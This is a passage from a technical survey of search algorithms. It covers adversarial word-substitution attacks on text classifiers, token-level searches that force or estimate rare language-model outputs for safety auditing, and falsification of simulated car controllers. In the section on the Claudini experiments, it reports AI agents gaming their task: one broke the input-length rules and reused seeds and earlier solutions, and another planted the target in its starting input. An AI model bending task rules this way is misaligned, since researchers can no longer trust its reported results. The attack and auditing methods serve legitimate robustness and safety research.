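| PWWS | 58.2% | 71 | 58.2% | 395 |
| Greedy | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam, width 8 | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
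| Genetic algorithm | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Choosing words in random order did almost as well as ranking them by importance, with about half the queries. But random order did worse with HowNet substitutes on Yelp, where it succeeded on 72.3% of reviews, compared with 92.3% for importance ranking.

The PWWS results suggest that BESA's lead could come from how it ranks words rather than from annealing. PWWS doesn't use annealing, but like BESA it takes the actual substitutes into account when ranking words. With HowNet substitutes on MR, PWWS succeeded on 73.6% of sentences, compared with 53.6% for ranking by an unknown-word marker. On Yelp, it also changed about a third fewer words. Both improvements came from the difference in ranking, but PWWS used more queries, 205 instead of 58 on MR.

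The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm each keep a population of 60 sentences. The genetic algorithm combines pairs of them, favouring the better ones, and then replaces a random word in each new sentence with the best substitute. In the particle swarm, each sentence changes randomly and also takes words from its own best earlier version and from the best sentence in the population. Both methods keep working on worse sentences, but this rarely justified the extra queries. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one. The particle swarm's success rate was 1.2% higher than beam search's on average, but it used 6.3 times as many queries (leaving out one extreme case).

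Comparing greedy search with beam search comes closest to isolating the value of keeping worse candidates, because the two differ only in how many sentences they keep each round. Across the 15 comparisons, keeping eight sentences instead of one raised the success rate by 0.2 to 6.4 percentage points and multiplied the number of queries by 1.6 to 7.

Greedy search isn't necessarily elitist, though. In Yoo and colleagues' pseudo-code, it makes the best available replacement even if every replacement raises the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Unlike the Metropolis rule on CLIFF, it can't undo that replacement at the next step, because it never changes a word twice. The benchmark did not include annealing or a greedy search that stops when no replacement helps.

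### Which search to use at each budget

Yoo and colleagues also measured success at query limits of up to 20,000 for Yelp and 3,000 for MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, importance ranking reached a fairly high success rate with few queries, but greedy and beam search overtook it at larger budgets. The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm lagged behind.

Importance ranking leads early because it uses fewer queries per replacement. With five substitutes per word, greedy or beam search on a 150-word review uses 750 queries to choose its first replacement. Importance ranking uses 150 queries to rank the words, and with the remaining 600 it could replace 120 of them at five queries each. At larger budgets the extra comparisons become useful, because greedy and beam search test each replacement with the earlier ones in place and can find combinations that a fixed order misses.

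Ranking is less useful for very small budgets and short texts. A search in random order can start replacing words immediately, so it did better than importance ranking at the smallest budgets but fell behind at larger ones. On SNLI, where the attack changes a short sentence, ranking often used more queries than it saved. With WordNet substitutes, greedy search averaged 19 queries on SNLI and succeeded 49.6% of the time, compared with 30 queries and 47.3% for importance ranking.

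Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and importance ranking for longer ones. When the number of queries doesn't matter, they suggest beam search or a particle swarm for long texts instead.

### Metropolis–Hastings on sentences

Metropolis–Hastings is the Metropolis rule with a correction for uneven proposals, and it can sample sentences from a chosen distribution. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, gave each sentence x the weight

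π(x) = LM(x)·C(x),

where LM(x) is the probability of the sentence under a language model and C(x) is the classifier's probability for a wrong label. The search therefore prefers fluent sentences that mislead the classifier. It goes through the words in order and proposes replacements, insertions and deletions. If g(x′|x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x, it accepts x′ with probability

min(1, π(x′)·g(x|x′) / (π(x)·g(x′|x))).

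If each change were as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the rule would accept a sentence with half the current one's weight half the time. Because the rule uses the ratio of the two weights, it can't have a temperature thousands of times too high, as BESA did.

For word replacements, though, the proposal calculates π for 30 candidate words and picks one with probability proportional to π. Substituting this proposal into the acceptance formula cancels the weights of the old and new sentences. The rule then accepts the replacement if the old word is among the 30 candidates and rejects it otherwise, however much better or worse the new sentence is. The search can still move to a worse sentence, because the proposal sometimes picks one.

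Each proposal to replace a word takes about 30 queries. Zhang and colleagues allowed 200 proposals per text, or up to 6,000 queries. The attack that used only the classifier's outputs accepted 17.9% of its proposals on IMDB and 9.7% on SNLI, so most of its queries went to proposals it then rejected.

On IMDB, the Metropolis–Hastings attack and a genetic algorithm both succeeded on 98.7% of reviews, averaging 1,372 and 1,428 queries respectively. The difference was larger on SNLI, where Metropolis–Hastings succeeded on 86.6% of examples with an average of 682 queries, and the genetic algorithm succeeded on 76.8% with 972. A version of the Metropolis–Hastings attack that used the classifier's gradients to choose the 30 candidates did better still, averaging 748 queries on IMDB and 525 on SNLI.

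The comparison is unfair because the Metropolis–Hastings attack didn't require substitutes to have similar meanings. In one SNLI example, a man holds a microphone in front of his mouth, and the second sentence places a device "near his mouth". The attack changed "mouth" to "car", and the classifier no longer predicted that the second sentence followed from the first. This prediction was correct, but it still counted as a successful attack. Yoo and colleagues criticised the lack of this constraint and left the attack out of their benchmark because they could not replicate its results.

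*Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2024) describes an attack that first finds a text that misleads the classifier, using random moves that vary the number of words changed. It then uses Metropolis–Hastings to make the changes less noticeable.

### Cheaper ways to choose the words

More recent work has mostly tried to reduce the queries spent choosing which words to change. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) keeps WordNet replacement the same and varies only how words are chosen. One method removes half the text to find which half matters more, then keeps dividing that half until a single word is left. For a 215-word review, this finds the first word to change in about 16 queries instead of 215.

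Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the halving method used more queries on IMDB than testing every word, averaging 484 compared with 425. It tended to choose less influential words, so it had to change 9% of the text instead of 7%. A combined method first finds the most important sentence and then tests the words within it. Its best version averaged 362 queries, with almost the same success rate. Against Llama 3, a much larger language model, the sentence-based versions needed 436 to 459 queries, slightly more than the 430 for testing every word. So the savings depended on the classifier, even when the replacement method was the same.

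*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) searches for sets of words instead of ranking words one at a time. Using only the predicted label, it keeps a small set of words intact, hides others at random, and measures how often the label stays the same. If the label almost never changes, the set probably contains the words the classifier relies on, so the attack replaces those. In one film review, keeping "great" alone wasn't enough to keep the label stable, but keeping both "great" and "character" was.

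With 100 queries, PivotAttack fooled BERT on 47.5% of MR sentences, while the best of seven competitors fooled it on 41.3%. On Yelp, PivotAttack succeeded on 9.7% of reviews, the same as its closest competitor. Hiding each word of an average Yelp review once would take more than 100 queries.

Liang and colleagues also replaced the chosen sets of words with random ones. Against an LSTM, this lowered the success rate from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. Choosing the right words helped, but at this budget the attack with random sets still had more than four-fifths of the original success rate.

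### Rejecting a move before querying it

In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) apply a Metropolis–Hastings-style rule in a way that needs fewer queries. Their attack also uses only the classifier's labels. It first replaces random words until the label flips, then searches for a version closer to the original that still fools the classifier.

LBA decides whether to accept a candidate before querying the classifier, whereas the usual search loop queries first. LBA estimates how promising a candidate is from its similarity to the original text, the number of changed words, its fluency, and how often changing that position has led to a wrong label so far. It compares this estimate with the one for the current text and decides at random whether to accept the candidate, with a higher probability for more promising ones. LBA queries only the candidates it accepts, so rejected ones use none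 of the query budget.

LBA and the other label-only attacks in the comparison used the same method to find a starting text, so their success rates were identical. They differed in how much of the text they changed. The table gives the share of words changed in attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | Query budget | LBA | Best other label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| MR | 150 | 12.1% | 14.4% |
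| Yelp | 200 | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| Yelp | 600 | 6.6% | 11.3% |

The advantage was largest on the smallest budgets, where avoiding a wasted query matters most. But changing fewer words didn't always preserve the meaning. When ten volunteers labelled altered MR reviews, they gave LBA's texts the original label 70.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% to 67.5% for the other attacks. Some of the classifier's apparent errors may therefore have been reasonable readings of the new text.

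Guo and colleagues tested the two parts of the estimate separately. The attack changed 16.6% of the words in MR reviews with only the quality measures, 19.6% with only the record of influential positions, and 14.0% with both. They did not test a version that used the same estimate but accepted only improvements, so it is unclear whether the gain came from sometimes accepting a less promising text or from screening candidates before querying the classifier.

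## Language-model inputs: searching token by token for rare outputs

LBA saved queries by estimating how promising a text was before sending it to the classifier. Someone who has a language model's parameters can make such estimates with far less computation, because one gradient calculation predicts the effect of every possible one-token change to the input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) built a Metropolis–Hastings search on these predictions to measure how often a model produces a particular rare output. The search therefore has to visit ordinary inputs as well as those that trigger the output. On the largest of three small models, it gave better estimates than the alternatives they tried, but for the rarest outputs it often found no example, so its estimate was zero.

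### Predicting the effect of a token swap

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. If any token can go in any position, a 26-token input has about 1.25 million neighbours that differ from it in one token, compared with fifty for the ten-word sentence with five substitutes per word.

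A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token. Wu and Hilton had their models always output the token with the highest logit, so a search for inputs that produce a given token can use that token's logit as its objective.

There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so it isn't obvious how to take a gradient. The usual trick is to write the choice at each position as a list of 48,262 numbers, with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other. The network's first step multiplies this list by a table of numbers, and the multiplication works just as well for a list that is 90% one token and 10% another. The objective then has a slope for every token at every position. If g(a) is the slope for the current token and g(b) the slope for another token at the same position, the predicted effect of replacing a with b is

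g(b) − g(a).

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this prediction for all 1.25 million swaps. Attackers who saw only an image classifier's scores needed many queries to estimate a gradient.

The prediction is reliable only if the objective changes in a nearly straight line between the two tokens. A swap changes the list from all of one token to all of another, skipping the mixtures in between, which never occur in real text. Suppose replacing a share u of token a with token b changes the objective by 4u − 6u². The slope at u = 0 is 4, so the predicted gain is 4, but the complete swap (u = 1) lowers the objective by 2.

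Tokens also interact, as in Wu and Hilton's example of a logit that is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. Suppose the logit is 7 when they match and 0 when they don't, and the network detects a match by taking the dot product of the two tokens' vectors. For an input that ends in a, b, the gradient correctly gives a gain of 7 for changing either token to match the other. But making both changes gives b, a, which still doesn't match, so the total gain is 0 rather than the 14 expected from adding the two gains. A search therefore has to recalculate the gradient after each swap.

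If the last three tokens all have to match, the gradient can be useless. While all three differ, no single swap can make them all match, and a network that multiplies the three lists has a gradient of zero for every token. The search stays on a plateau until two of the tokens happen to match.

### Drawing inputs from a different distribution

Wu and Hilton start with a distribution p(x) over inputs and ask how likely the model is to output a target token when the input comes from p. If that probability is 10⁻⁷, a sample of 65,536 random inputs has only a 0.65% chance of including one that produces the token. Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution, q, under which the output is more common, and weights each draw by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the change of distribution.

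Their search, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), uses

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(s(x)/T),

where s(x) is the target token's logit and T is the temperature. This q strikes a balance between a high average score and staying close to p. A high temperature leaves the inputs much as they were, while a low one concentrates on those with the highest scores. The temperature stays fixed, so there is no cooling schedule.

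In the matching example, suppose the input is two tokens, each drawn uniformly from 1,000 options, and the rare output appears exactly when they match. Its true probability is 0.001. At T = 1, q gives each matching pair e⁷, or about 1,100, times the weight of a non-matching pair, so 52% of draws from q match.

Wu and Hilton also tested a simpler method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS). It chooses the token at each position independently and favours tokens whose slope is high on average. In the example, independent choices can make matches more common only by favouring particular tokens. If ITGIS put nearly all the probability on one token, almost every draw would match, but the draws would hardly ever include the other 999 matching pairs. The estimate would usually be about one in a million, a thousand times too low.

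### The gradient-guided proposal

MHIS has no direct way to draw from q, because q depends on the whole input at once. It takes a random walk that visits inputs in the right proportions in the long run. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random position i in the current input x.
2. Calculate the slope g(v) of the target logit for every token v at that position.
3. Draw a replacement with probability proportional to p_i(v)·exp(g(v)/T), where p_i(v) is the token's original probability at that position.
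4. Run the model on the new input x′ and accept it with probability min(1, r).

If φ(x′|x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x, the acceptance ratio is

r = (p_i(x′_i)/p_i(x_i)) · exp((s(x′) − s(x))/T) · φ(x|x′)/φ(x′|x).

The first two factors multiply to q(x′)/q(x), and the third corrects for any difference between the probabilities of proposing a swap and its reverse. The search also needs the gradient at the new input to compute the probability of the reverse swap.

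Wu and Hilton adapted MHIS's proposal from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an optimiser that uses slopes to find promising token swaps and makes the one that improves the objective most. GCG always tries to improve the objective, whereas MHIS sometimes proposes a token with a lower slope.

Substituting the proposal into the formula gives r = 1 when the gradient predicts the effect of a swap exactly, so the rule accepts every proposal, even one that lowers the score. The proposal already suggests worse tokens as rarely as q requires, so rejections only have to correct the gradient's errors. For example, if the slopes are the same at both inputs but the real change in score is 2 less than predicted, then at T = 1, r is e⁻² and the search accepts the swap 14% of the time.

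### From a random walk to a probability

MHIS estimates the constant in q from the same inputs it records. Combining this with the weights p(x)/q(x) gives a simple formula for the probability of the rare output:

(sum of exp(−s/T) over recorded inputs that produce it) / (sum of exp(−s/T) over all recorded inputs).

(The last line of the pseudo-code in the paper has the weight upside down, but the formula in its text is right.)

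In the matching example at T = 1, 1,000 draws from q contain about 523 matches and 477 other pairs. Each match has a weight of e⁻⁷, or 0.00091, and each other pair has a weight of 1. The estimated probability of a match is 0.477/477.5, or 0.001, which is correct. A sample of 1,000 draws from the original distribution would contain no match 37% of the time.

This calculation needs the worse inputs. An elitist search would stay on matching pairs once it found one, and if it recorded only those, the formula would give a probability of 100%. Such a search can show that a rare output is possible, but it can't measure how rare that output is.

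A temperature that is too low causes the same problem. At T = 0.5, 99.9% of draws match, and 1,000 independent draws all match 44% of the time, which again gives an estimate of 100%. A random walk would do worse, because it would leave a matching pair only about once in 1,200 steps. At T = 10, only 0.2% of draws match, which is little better than random sampling.

### Results on three small models

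Wu and Hilton tested their methods on transformer language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, pieces of Python code, and English and Spanish words. Inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long, and the tokens in each input were independent of one another.

To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or all the tokens in that range when there were fewer. Each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per target.

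Two of the methods don't search for examples. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's last internal activations on 65,536 random inputs and splits each set of activations into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, to create 4.3 billion artificial samples. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

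The loss for a true probability p and an estimate q̂ was

p/q̂ − ln(p/q̂) − 1.

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve that replaced zeros with a small positive number. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

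| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents random sampling, which would rarely produce any of the targets. ITGIS did best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model, and they performed about equally on the two-layer model. Even the best estimates were rough. On the four-layer model, MHIS was typically off by a factor of about five after the adjustment, compared with 14 for the constant guess.

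Wu and Hilton think MHIS does better on larger models because those models respond less linearly and depend more on interactions between tokens. Results on one of the distributions support this. Its inputs pair letters with words that start with them, then end with a random letter for which the model must supply a word, so a good answer depends on both that letter and the pattern in the earlier pairs. MHIS had a lower loss than ITGIS on the four-layer model (0.55 vs. 2.30) but a higher loss on the one-layer model (1.23 vs. 0.80). With Spanish words, however, ITGIS did better on all three models.

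The budgets were not equal. MHIS ran 32 random walks of 3,072 steps each, using 98,304 inputs in total, 50% more than ITGIS. It discarded the first 1,024 steps of each walk, when the inputs still depended on the starting point, and recorded the remaining 65,536. MHIS and ITGIS also needed backward passes, which the budget did not count. Both had to run a new search for each target, while QLD used the same 65,536 samples for all 256 targets.

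The budget also excluded tuning. For each combination of model, distribution and search method, Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures between 0.2 and 5 on 100 targets that were more common than those in the main test, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. At 65,536 calls per trial, tuning each combination took 59 million calls, or about 230,000 for each of the 256 targets in the main test. The best temperature for MHIS ranged from 0.67 to 3.34, so a temperature that suited one distribution could work poorly for another.

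The experiments did not test MHIS's random walk with proposals drawn without a gradient. Both MHIS and ITGIS use token gradients, so we can't infer from MHIS's lead over ITGIS how much the gradients contributed.

### When the search finds no example

If none of the recorded inputs produces the target, the estimate is zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻²⁰. So estimating a probability this way is at least as hard as finding an example. Wu and Hilton show why this is a limitation with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that changes unpredictably with any change to the input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because the outputs behave like random numbers.

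Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same models and targets and found that this failure was common. For the rarest targets, estimates from MHIS and ITGIS often fell to zero. The fitted curve in the original evaluation had reduced the effect, but fitting it required the true probabilities, which someone auditing a real model wouldn't know.

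They dropped the adjustment and used a loss that puts a large but finite penalty on an estimate of zero. They also fixed a bug in QLD that had made it look worse than it was. The table gives their results when the loss treats overestimates and underestimates about equally.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
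| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

QLD now did far better than both token searches, reversing the original ranking. The size of the gap depends on how heavily the loss penalises an estimate of zero, and the token searches' losses fell steeply when Parulekar and Liu reduced that penalty. An estimate of zero is still a serious error in a safety test, because it makes a rare failure look impossible.

GA-AMLS, the paper's own method, searches over the model's last internal activations instead of tokens, since activations can change by small amounts. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations, keeps the highest-scoring 40%, copies them to restore the original number, and changes the copies using a Metropolis–Hastings rule. A change may lower the score, but not below the level set by the last selection. The method then raises the level and repeats. Multiplying the shares that survive each round gives the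 probability of the rare output, and reaching 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds at 40% each.

Some of the activations this search finds may not correspond to any real input. Its results also depend on an assumption about how often extreme activations occur. In a small test on 12 hexadecimal targets, 8% of its estimates were at least a thousand times too low, but that share rose to 92% when Parulekar and Liu assumed a bell curve instead of a distribution with more extreme values. GA-AMLS took 3 to 7 times as long per target as the token searches and 300 to 400 times as long as QLD.

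The better method depends on which kind of error matters more. QLD tends to overestimate, so it beat GA-AMLS on all three models when the loss penalized underestimates more heavily. The "true" probabilities are also uncertain. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² inputs, which gives a standard error of 48%, compared with about 5% at 10⁻⁷.

### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

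Wu and Hilton's setting is also limited to inputs made of independent tokens, rather than natural prompts, and to single-token outputs. Several 2026 papers instead keep the prompt fixed and study how often sampling from the model produces a rare piece of text.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used Metropolis–Hastings on whole outputs, with moves that regenerate the end of the current text. They studied a small model trained on children's stories and asked how often it writes something very hard to read. They increased the search's bias toward difficult text in ten stages of 40,000 steps, much as annealing lowers the temperature. With about 400 million generated tokens, the search found outputs orders of magnitude rarer than those found by ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens.

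The estimates for the rarest outputs had not settled by the end of the runs. When Dorman and colleagues compared the full runs with their first halves, some estimates changed by nearly their whole value, so only the order of magnitude is likely to be right. The search also found odd solutions, such as nonsense words that repeat one syllable dozens of times. A readability formula that counts characters per word gives these words very high scores, and the model assigned them quite a high probability once it had begun repeating.

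The readability score changes gradually, so small improvements can guide the search. Dorman and colleagues point out that a property that is zero for nearly every output needs a smoother substitute that rises as the output gets closer to having the property. Without one, the search can't detect partial progress, just like an attacker who sees only labels.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) compared this kind of search with their own method on events whose probabilities they could check. They report that the Metropolis–Hastings search found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the search's local changes, which make isolated groups of rare outputs hard to find. The evidence comes from the developers of a competing method, but it agrees with what Parulekar and Liu found for token searches over inputs.

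Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting training. The method needs full access to the model and a smooth training signal that leads towards the event.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the extra training by sampling only from the original model. The method periodically moves its budget towards unfinished outputs that look more likely to end in the rare event, based on the model's internal activations. The paper reports better efficiency and reliability than random sampling on safety-related tasks.

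### Forcing random token sequences

A search that only has to find an input, not measure how common such inputs are, doesn't need to visit bad inputs in any particular proportion. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested their own search algorithms for this purpose. In one experiment, the algorithms had to find a 15-token input that made a language model output a given sequence of ten random tokens. Because the target was random, the algorithms couldn't exploit its meaning, and success depended on the quality of the search.

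The objective was a loss based on the probability of the target sequence, and a loss of zero meant that the model was certain to produce it. Each attempt had a budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations instead of a fixed number of queries, because some methods calculate gradients often and others mostly test candidates. For a model with seven billion parameters, this budget allows at most about 290,000 evaluations without gradients.

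Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two most successful agents, started with 33 published methods and their results. Its best algorithm used a continuous relaxation, which extends the idea behind token gradients. Each position holds a mixture of many tokens instead of just one. The search adjusts the mixtures in small steps along the gradient and gradually forces each one towards a single token. This avoids large jumps during the search, but the input must still end up as real tokens, and that last stage can undo some of the gains.

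The table compares the main results on Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the target models. The agent could see the training targets but not the held-out ones.

| Algorithm | Training loss | Held-out loss | Alternative settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published method, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 | none |
| Same method, tuned automatically | 1.70 | 2.45 | 100 |
| Relaxation, best version | 0.12 | 0.26 | 46 |
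| Relaxation, random changes after stagnation | 0.37 | not reported | 21 |
| Relaxation, return to best state, then random changes | 0.90 | not reported | 5 |

The last two algorithms count the steps since their last improvement. When the count reaches a limit, they replace some tokens at random and keep the result regardless of its loss. This is another way of accepting a worse candidate, but it happens only when the search seems stuck. It resembles the soft restarts in *Rewrite System Showdown* more than the Metropolis rule.

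Neither version matched the best one without random changes, but the agent tried at least twice as many settings for the winner. The training losses come from only five targets, and the winner's loss of 0.12 had a standard deviation of 0.2. A fair test would compare runs with and without the random changes, using the same relaxation and settings.

Relaxation did not guarantee success either. Several other relaxed versions had losses between 8 and 12, far worse than the published method with its default settings. The winning version combined two of the agent's earlier algorithms, one with a loss of 0.54 and the other with a loss of 9.1.

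The comparison with the tuned baseline is also uneven. The automatic tuner ran 100 trials for each of 25 published methods, 2,500 in all, whereas the agent's main run had 100 experiments. But the tuner could change only a method's settings, while the agent could rewrite the algorithm and learn from earlier results. The tuner also overfitted, as its training loss kept falling after its results on other targets stopped improving.

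A different agent, GPT-5.5, got a held-out loss of 0.04 by putting the target itself into the starting input, which was possible because the input was longer than the target. The researchers excluded this result because they wanted to compare search algorithms and the agent hadn't improved the search, but it shows how much a good starting point can lower the loss.

Agents also tried to get around the budget. In another run of the project, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it made the input longer than the rules allowed, searched through random seeds and started new attempts from its earlier solutions. The training loss fell sharply, but according to *Claudini* these tricks did not help on held-out targets.

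## Simulated controllers: finding a sequence of inputs that breaks a safety rule

The token searches could use tens of thousands of queries per target. Tests of a car or aircraft controller usually have far fewer, because each query is a complete simulation and some models take hours to run once. Each candidate is a sequence of inputs, such as throttle and brake settings over fifty seconds, and the search succeeds if the simulated system breaks a safety rule. Engineers call this falsification, and simulated annealing is a standard method for it. In a 2025 competition, however, an annealing tool usually needed more simulations than trying random inputs did.

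### From a safety rule to a number

Engineers write the rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over stretches of time, such as "the speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds". Knowing only whether a run broke the rule would give the search as little guidance as an attacker gets from labels alone. Falsification tools therefore calculate the rule's robustness, a number that is positive when the rule holds and negative when the system breaks it. The search minimizes this number and stops when it falls below zero.

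A few steps are enough to calculate it:

- For a condition such as "speed ≤ 120", take the margin, 120 minus the speed.
- For "not", reverse the sign.
- For "and", take the smaller of the two values. For "or", take the larger.
- For "always", take the smallest value over the period. For "at some point", take the largest.

The table applies this to the speed limit, with the speed measured at only three times.

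| Run | Speed at 5 s | Speed at 10 s | Speed at 15 s | Margins | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 95 | 118 | 60, 25, 2 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 117 | 117 | 60, 3, 3 | 3 |
| C | 80 | 110 | 121 | 40, 10, −1 | −1 |

Run C breaks the rule. Run A scores better than run B because only the highest speed counts, even though run B stays close to the limit for longer.

### Reducing a signal to control points

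A throttle signal can change at every instant, so the search chooses values at only a few control points and the tool fills in the rest. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) use seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, evenly spaced over 50 seconds. Each candidate is a list of ten numbers, with throttle values from 0 to 100 and brake values from 0 to 325.

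They test this encoding on a standard simulation of a car with an automatic transmission. With no braking and full throttle at only the first three points, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the first 20 seconds, which gives a robustness of 0.42. Full throttle at all seven points raises the peak to 120.2, which breaks the speed limit and lowers the robustness to −0.21.

The encoding also creates plateaus. The last two throttle points, at 41.7 and 50 seconds, can't affect the speed in the first 20 seconds, so a search that changes one of the ten numbers at random wastes a fifth of its simulations on moves that can't change the objective.

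Too few control points can rule out every plan that breaks the rule, while too many make the space harder to search. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried input values 1, 5 and 10 seconds apart on the same car. Annealing did best with 10-second spacing on a rule linking engine speed to vehicle speed, but with 1-second spacing on a rule about gear changes.

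Some inputs don't fit this encoding. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, point out that a search can't freely choose what a self-driving car's camera sees, because the images depend on where the car has driven. They vary the surroundings instead and let the simulator produce the images. Where it can, their method updates only the affected part of an earlier run, so testing a new candidate may take less computation than a full simulation.

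### Annealing over control points

S-TaLiRo and Breach are widely used falsification tools that run in MATLAB. Both treat the system as a black box and offer several search methods. Simulated annealing starts from a random list of control-point values, changes the list slightly, simulates the system with the new values and calculates the robustness of the result. It then uses the Metropolis rule to decide whether to keep the new values, counting any rise in robustness as the loss.

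Robustness is measured in the same units as the quantity the rule limits, which makes the temperature hard to choose. At T = 5, the Metropolis rule accepts a rise of 5 in the robustness of the speed limit 37% of the time. This rise is about 4% of the limit of 120. For a rule that limits the engine to 4,750 revolutions per minute (rpm), the same percentage of the limit is about 200, a rise the search would practically never accept at the same temperature. Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, rescale robustness to lie between 0 and 1 to help the neural networks that generate their test inputs. A common scale would also make temperatures easier to compare.

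Abbas and Fainekos published convergence proofs for annealing in falsification in 2012. Convergence describes long-run behavior, as in Hajek's theorem on slow cooling, so it doesn't guarantee a counterexample within 300 or 1,500 simulations. Annealing also can't find a counterexample that the control points are unable to represent.

A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the controller is safe. Peltomäki and Porres describe falsification as sound but not complete, meaning that the counterexamples it finds are real but it can miss faults.

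Annealing also uses only one number from each complete run. Akazaki and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning, in which a program monitors the simulated car and chooses the next input during the run. Their second baseline was the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the best inputs so far. Each method had 20 attempts of up to 200 simulations.

| Rule | Annealing | Cross-entropy | A3C (learning) | DDQN (learning) |
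|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0% | 0% | 65% | 100% |
| Engine speed and vehicle speed | 70% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| First gear must last | 20% | 85% | 75% | 10% |

The learning methods did much better on the first two rules. On the gear rule, DDQN did worst because it tends to choose extreme inputs, which don't break that rule. The query counts were equal, but the learning methods received feedback throughout each run. Akazaki and colleagues also reported the best time step for each method and rule, so the success rates don't include the simulations used to find it.

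### How robustness can mislead the search

Because the score is calculated by taking minimums and maximums, it often depends on a single moment, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call the critical time. For the speed limit, this is the moment of highest speed. A change that raises the speed at every other moment but not at the peak has no effect on the score, even if it brings the car closer to a plan that would break the rule.

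Rules that combine different quantities cause a further problem. One of the transmission rules requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. To break it, the car has to exceed 35 early without the engine ever reaching 3,000 rpm. The robustness is the larger of

peak engine speed − 3,000 and 35 − peak speed in the first 4 seconds.

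The table shows four possible runs.

| Run | Peak engine speed | Peak early speed | Engine part | Speed part | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,400 | 30 | 400 | 5 | 400 |
| 2 | 3,400 | 36 | 400 | −1 | 400 |
| 3 | 3,100 | 20 | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| 4 | 2,950 | 36 | −50 | −1 | −1 |

Run 2 goes fast enough to break the safety rule, but it scores no better than run 1. Run 3 scores much better than both, although its speed is further from the speed needed to break the rule. Going faster doesn't improve the score until the engine part falls to the size of the speed part. At T = 10, the Metropolis rule would accept a move from run 3 to run 2 about once in ten trillion trials.

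Dividing each part by its own limit changes the order. Run 2 is then the best of the three with a score of 0.13, followed by run 1 at 0.14 and run 3 at 0.43. The direction of the search therefore depends on the units, even though the rule hasn't changed.

*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the scale problem and describes ForeSee, a tool designed to avoid it. ForeSee measures one part of the rule at a time as a number and treats the other parts as true or false. A tree search chooses which part to measure, and a numerical optimiser then tries to reduce that number.

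Combined rules also weaken methods that model the score, such as Bayesian optimisation. Elimelech and colleagues note that these rules can violate its smoothness assumptions, and it can then perform much worse.

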